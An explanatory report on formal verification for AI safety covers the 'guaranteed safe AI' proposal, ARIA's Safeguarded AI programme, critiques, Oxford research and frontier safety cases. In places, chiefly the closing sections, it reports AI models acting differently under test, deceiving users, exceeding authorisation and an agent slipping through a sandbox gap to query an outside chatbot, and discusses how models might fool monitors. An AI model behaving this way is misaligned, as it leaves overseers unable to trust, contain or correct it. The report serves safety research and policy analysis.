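The count also excludes Abate's students. Shared publications can suggest a lineage that may not exist. For example, Lewis Hammond co-wrote a 2021 paper on rational verification with Abate, Kwiatkowska, fellow Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge and five others, but the paper doesn't show who supervised him.

Its subject is nonetheless close to AI safety researchers' concern about what happens when several AI agents pursue their own goals. Rational verification checks whether a bad state can occur in an equilibrium, like those PRISM-games computes, where every agent is acting in its own interest. Two delivery robots could block a corridor forever, but if each does better by letting the other pass, the blockage does not occur in any equilibrium. The conclusion depends on knowing the agents' goals, which is easier with delivery robots than with a large trained model. Abate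 later co-authored a 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, which directly addresses the safety of such models.

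## Whether mathematical guarantees can apply to frontier AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) called for mathematical safety guarantees for the most capable AI systems, including any that become more intelligent than people, and gave this approach its name. Its seventeen authors include Alessandro Abate and Joar Skalse, both at Oxford. Skalse was a lead author with David Dalrymple. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI may threaten human survival, and Clark Barrett, who works with Min Wu at Stanford.

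Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in frontier AI systems. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although testers had spent months evaluating it. A car that drives a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but 95% confidence in that failure rate would require about three million miles without help. Even then, the result holds only while conditions stay the same, and an advanced AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

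### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

Suppose an AI system decides how much water to release from a reservoir that is 6 metres deep and overflows at 10. In the world model, rain and rivers add between 0 and 2 metres an hour. The specification requires the level to stay below 10 metres for the next three hours. If the system proposes to release 0.5 metres an hour, the level could reach 6 + 3 × 1.5 = 10.5 metres, so the verifier rejects the plan. If it proposes 1 metre an hour, the level can't go above 6 + 3 × 1 = 9 metres, and the plan goes ahead.

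The verifier checks the plan, which might have come from a network of any size or from a person, so it doesn't need to look inside the AI system. A local robustness proof, by contrast, is about the network itself and relates inputs to outputs, for example by showing that every photograph close to a given one gets the same label. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that relate inputs to outcomes, such as whether a reservoir overflows or a person gets hurt, and stating those requires a model of the world. Kwiatkowska's group had made a similar move from functions to models in FUN2MODEL. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest writing specifications in the logic PCTL, which the group's PRISM software uses for statements such as "the probability of an overflow within three hours is at most 1%".

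The paper grades each part by how much safety it would give. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. DeepConcolic, the Liverpool tool that uses information about neurons to choose new tests, fits the description of level 5. The Oxford bounds on P_safe and the barrier functions from Delft fit level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. Some of the lineage's methods therefore already meet the paper's standard for a verifier, but they are weaker on specifications and world models. Their specifications are mostly hand-written and narrow, which is level 3 of 7, and the proofs about images have no world model. A specification at the top level would completely encode everything people might want in every context, and nobody expects to write one soon.

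### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a British programme with a budget of £59m. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, hired Dalrymple to direct it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that this demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", much like the verifier at the reservoir.

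ARIA has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it called off a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA put the £18m set aside for this work into software tools instead.

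ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. It said that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is of limited use if people can download a powerful model and run it without one. Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, and is due to end in late 2027.

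The current plan is for large numbers of AI agents to write software and proofs that it is correct. A small trusted program checks each proof. Dalrymple argues that this is also good training for AI models, because a model can sometimes pass tests by cheating, while a proof has to cover every case. ARIA is spending £22m, more than a third of the programme's budget, on eight projects to test the approach on real software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

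This work mostly verifies what AI systems produce, and only occasionally the systems themselves. The methods of the Oxford lineage are still relevant to it. Ammann says the tools should be able to store and check evidence such as barrier functions and branch and bound, and to describe systems such as neural networks that control physical equipment.

ARIA's main programme page describes the eight projects without naming the teams, so it is unclear from the page whether Oxford researchers hold any of the awards. The one clear personal link is Agustín Martínez Suñé, a former Oxford research associate who is now the programme's science and technology lead. ARIA reviews further proposals every quarter and expects to fund a small number. The UK AI Security Institute has funded, through the Alignment Project, work on rare failures by Xiaowei Huang, who is part of the Oxford lineage.

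### The size of the networks

The verifiers in this report can't handle networks anywhere near the size of a frontier model. The largest network in the branch-and-bound papers from Oxford and DeepMind had 4,804 neurons. DLV had searched VGG16, which has 138 million weights, but its guarantee was heavily qualified. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, over a thousand times as many as VGG16. Faster computers won't close the gap by themselves, because each undecided neuron can double the number of pieces that a verifier has to examine.

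Dalrymple and colleagues agree that formal verification is often hard, even for fairly simple programs. They propose verifying something smaller than the network. The reservoir plan took one line of arithmetic to check, however complicated the system that proposed it. They make the same point with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any policy for playing it well.

Finding a proof is also much harder than checking one. An untrusted AI system can do the searching, while the checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. If the system makes a mistake or tries to deceive its users, the checker rejects the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training such a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world, and letting it act only by sending statements to a theorem prover.

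In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes another approach to the problem. A tool examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers the network was not trained on. He calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, well-known algorithm, but there may be no short program that does what a large language model does.

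Checking outputs works best when the output is a plan, a program or a design, which excludes much of what people use AI for. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his comments on their paper, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He expects anyone who built only verified tools to lose out to competitors.

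The paper replies that a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model, but can reuse a good specification and a good verifier at little extra cost. This is plausible for the reservoir, where one checker could serve any number of AI systems, but much less so for proofs about a network's weights, which have to be redone after each round of training.

### Writing down "harmless"

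The reservoir specification is incomplete because it allows a plan that keeps the level below 10 metres by releasing 5 metres of water at once, which may flood a town downstream. An engineer would notice this and add a limit on the flow. With a general-purpose assistant, someone would have to notice an endless number of such omissions.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

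Dickson (2024) gives misinformation as another example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, but a rule against false statements would miss it. The Liverpool group's 2026 paper describes a concrete case of this danger, in which AI agents deceive with true evidence.

The most convincing reply to Dickson is to seek guarantees of simpler properties. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that someone could specify today, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right password, that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, or that a chip works only in one place. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he ignored these and attacked a much harder proposal, to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA is safe. The paper contains both. One of its longer examples is an AI "bioengineering agent"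 that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson's criticism is fair for that example but doesn't apply to blocking a list of known pathogens.

Another reply is to write the specification for the whole system. A specification for a complete self-driving car can define a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. This helps with cars because the bad outcome is a physical event, but it doesn't help with a chatbot that persuades someone to do something foolish.

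Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too. Training a model to maximise a reward requires defining that reward, and a learned reward can be wrong. But a mistaken specification does more damage to an argument that depends on proof, because a developer who relies on testing can have people read the model's answers and notice a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

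The hardest case may be a system that can manipulate people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends the approach partly as a way to use systems that have become unsafe to talk to directly. A commenter asks how anyone would write a specification that an AI won't exploit human psychology, or produce a model of psychology that is sure to cover every reaction. The 2024 paper proposes letting the modelled person do anything within a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A small set will leave out some of what real people do, but if the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, the verifier will hardly ever be able to approve one.

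### From the model to the world

Suppose a freak storm adds 3 metres an hour to the reservoir. The verified plan to release 1 metre an hour now brings the water to 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 metres, and the reservoir overflows. The proof was correct, but only under the assumption that such storms don't occur.

Dickson considers this the most serious objection, and his best example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

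Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person by simulation, Dickson writes, would require modeling a body of some 36 trillion human cells for years. It would also require knowing the body's starting state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem of starting states and propose, in one sentence of a footnote, inferring them from data and being conservative.

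Dickson overstates his case when he says that most supporters of guaranteed safe AI want failure rates of 0%. Martínez Suñé, the former Oxford researcher now at ARIA, replied that a specification can itself allow a certain probability of harm, and the paper's definition permits this. The definition also allows for errors in the model. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if storms beyond the model's limit occur in at most 0.1% of hours, the three-hour plan is safe with probability at least 0.999³, or 99.7%.

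The same formula gives only 37% for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving plans for short periods and checking the model against observations in between. If the water rises faster than the model allows, a simpler backup system takes over. The monitoring is needed because the guarantee is conditional on the world model, though another commenter argues that nobody who had a guarantee would need to monitor it. A bigger difficulty is estimating ε. Engineers can use a century of rainfall records, but no such records exist for the first AI system able to do something dangerous.

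Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest argument is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate world models must be possible, because the system would need one. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

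Even a correct proof may not apply to the machine in use. Dickson asks how a user would know that a DNA synthesiser matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden circuit or manufacturing fault. With a chatbot on the internet, the user has nothing to inspect. He concludes that such proofs would need constant physical inspections. By 2026 ARIA saw the problem similarly. Ammann writes that people need good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in question, and lists this among the programme's open challenges.

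Dickson also predicted that help from AI would come too late, perhaps only with superintelligence. He made an exception for theorem proving, where he thought AI probably would help, and ARIA is now betting on roughly that. According to Ammann's plan, AI agents can write more software in an hour than teams of people used to write in months. In the plan's footnoted example, which is a little more modest, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a person between 2 and 17 weeks. At either speed, proofs may take much less work to write, and in cybersecurity most of the relevant environment is code. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not because of Dickson, but it now focuses mostly on the area where he said formal verification works.

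### Oxford's work on language models

Kwiatkowska's group has moved towards large models but has not tried to verify an entire one. Four papers on the publication list of the University of Oxford's FUN2MODEL project show the range of this work. One, STR-Cert (2024), certifies the robustness of networks that read text in images, including some transformers.

"Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", by Thomas Kleine Buening, Jiarui Gan, Debmalya Mandal and Kwiatkowska, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train a language model to behave as people want. Raters compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. A procedure is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by lying about their preferences.

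Whether raters can gain by lying depends on how a developer combines their answers. Suppose three raters are deciding how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and they want 2, 4 and 9. If the developer takes the average, honest answers give 5, but the second rater can get the 4 she wants by claiming to want 1, since (2 + 1 + 9) / 3 = 4. If the developer takes the middle value instead, honest answers already give 4, and the result stays at 4 even if the first rater claims 0 and the third claims 10. Nobody gains by lying, but the middle value takes no account of how strongly the third rater feels. Feedback on a language model is more complicated, because raters compare answers and one model has to serve everyone on every subject.

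A theorem of this kind is about the training procedure, so the size of the network doesn't matter. It also bears on the problem of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide by collective deliberation which risks are acceptable, and Ammann wants methods for combining the preferences of different groups. People may try to sway any such method by exaggerating their preferences. A strategyproof procedure removes one reason to mislead the developer, but honest raters can still be wrong about what is safe, and the trained model may not do what they asked for.

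In another 2025 paper, Pedro Orvalho and Kwiatkowska test whether language models still understand a program after a change that doesn't affect what it does. For example, "if x > 0, return a; otherwise return b" means the same as "if x ≤ 0, return b; otherwise return a". A model that correctly predicts the result of the first version but not the second has probably relied on how the code looks.

This applies the idea of local robustness to programs. Two versions of a program, unlike two versions of a photograph, can be proved equivalent, so there is no doubt about the right answer. But the evidence about the model still comes from tests, and good results on one set of changes don't guarantee good results on others.

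Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's PyVeritas, also from 2025, is closer to what ARIA is doing. A language model translates a Python program into C, and an established tool then checks every way the C version can run, up to a fixed number of steps. The weak point here is the translation, because if the language model makes a mistake, the tool's result may not apply to the original Python program.

### Three ideas of safety

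The word "safe" means something different to each of the groups in this dispute. The table gives the main contrasts.

| | Oxford's verification groups | Guaranteed safe AI | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system is safe if | a stated property holds for every input in a set, or with a stated probability | its effects on the world stay acceptable, according to a world model | it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk |
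| Accepted evidence | proofs, counterexamples and bounds on probabilities | proofs and bounds, or estimates that approach a bound with more computing | tests, attacks by red teams, monitoring and a reasoned argument |
| Typical worries | a fatal car crash, a biased hiring system | anything from disinformation to human extinction | agents that deceive users or escape from their test environment |

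In its report on CORDIS, Oxford's FUN2MODEL team cites Uber's fatal accident and Amazon's automated hiring system as causes for concern. The team writes that success would bring "major advances in the quest towards provably robust and beneficial AI". Dalrymple and colleagues also use the term "provably beneficial", for a system that can be shown to serve the interests of the person it works with. The two groups share a vocabulary and an ambition, but FUN2MODEL's results were mostly about small networks, games and robots.

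In their passage on neural network verification, Dalrymple and colleagues cite introductions by Aws Albarghouthi and by their co-author Sanjit Seshia, but nothing by Kwiatkowska's group. They cite Abate several times, including his work with Skalse on reward functions and a 2020 paper with Daniel Kroening on generating provably safe controllers. Oxford's connection to guaranteed safe AI is therefore mainly through Abate's group, not through the line of research that began with DLV.

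*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an article on the foundations of frontier safety cases, cites the 2024 paper along with Google DeepMind's safety framework and a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. The citation shows that researchers who write about safety cases know of the idea, but it gives little indication of whether they would accept a proof as evidence or ask for one.

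### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then set out how a developer could make such a case for training a new model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure this would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

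OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it now uses safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The company relies on several layers of protection, and verification would suit some much better than others.

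The best candidate for a mathematical guarantee is the sandbox, the isolated set of computers on which OpenAI trains and tests its models. The proof would have to show that nothing inside can reach the live internet. Engineers can write this as a specification, and the world model is a description of computers and network settings. OpenAI currently has teams of its strongest models try to break out. They may miss a gap, whereas a proof would cover every route in the description, but only those routes. If engineers had forgotten the service through which the agent reached the chatbot, they might have left it out of the description too. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware.

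Monitoring is harder to guarantee. OpenAI's monitors check a model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unsafe behaviour, but there is no formula for an unsafe intention, so nobody can prove that a monitor catches them all. Testers can estimate how often it misses the cases they know about, and a method like Liverpool's for rare failures might help. Multiplying the failure rates of several monitors could underestimate how often they all fail, because a model clever enough to fool one may well fool the others in the same way.

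It is hardest to see how verification could help with the model's own alignment. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Tests were enough for that decision because some bad behaviour is enough to show that a model isn't ready, but a safety case has to support the conclusion that a model is ready. Part of the problem can still be made precise. A small verified program could enforce the rule "Never contact an outside service without permission" by checking every request the model sends to the network and blocking those that lack approval. This would work whatever the model was trying to do, but the program couldn't tell whether the model had been honest about the reason for a request.
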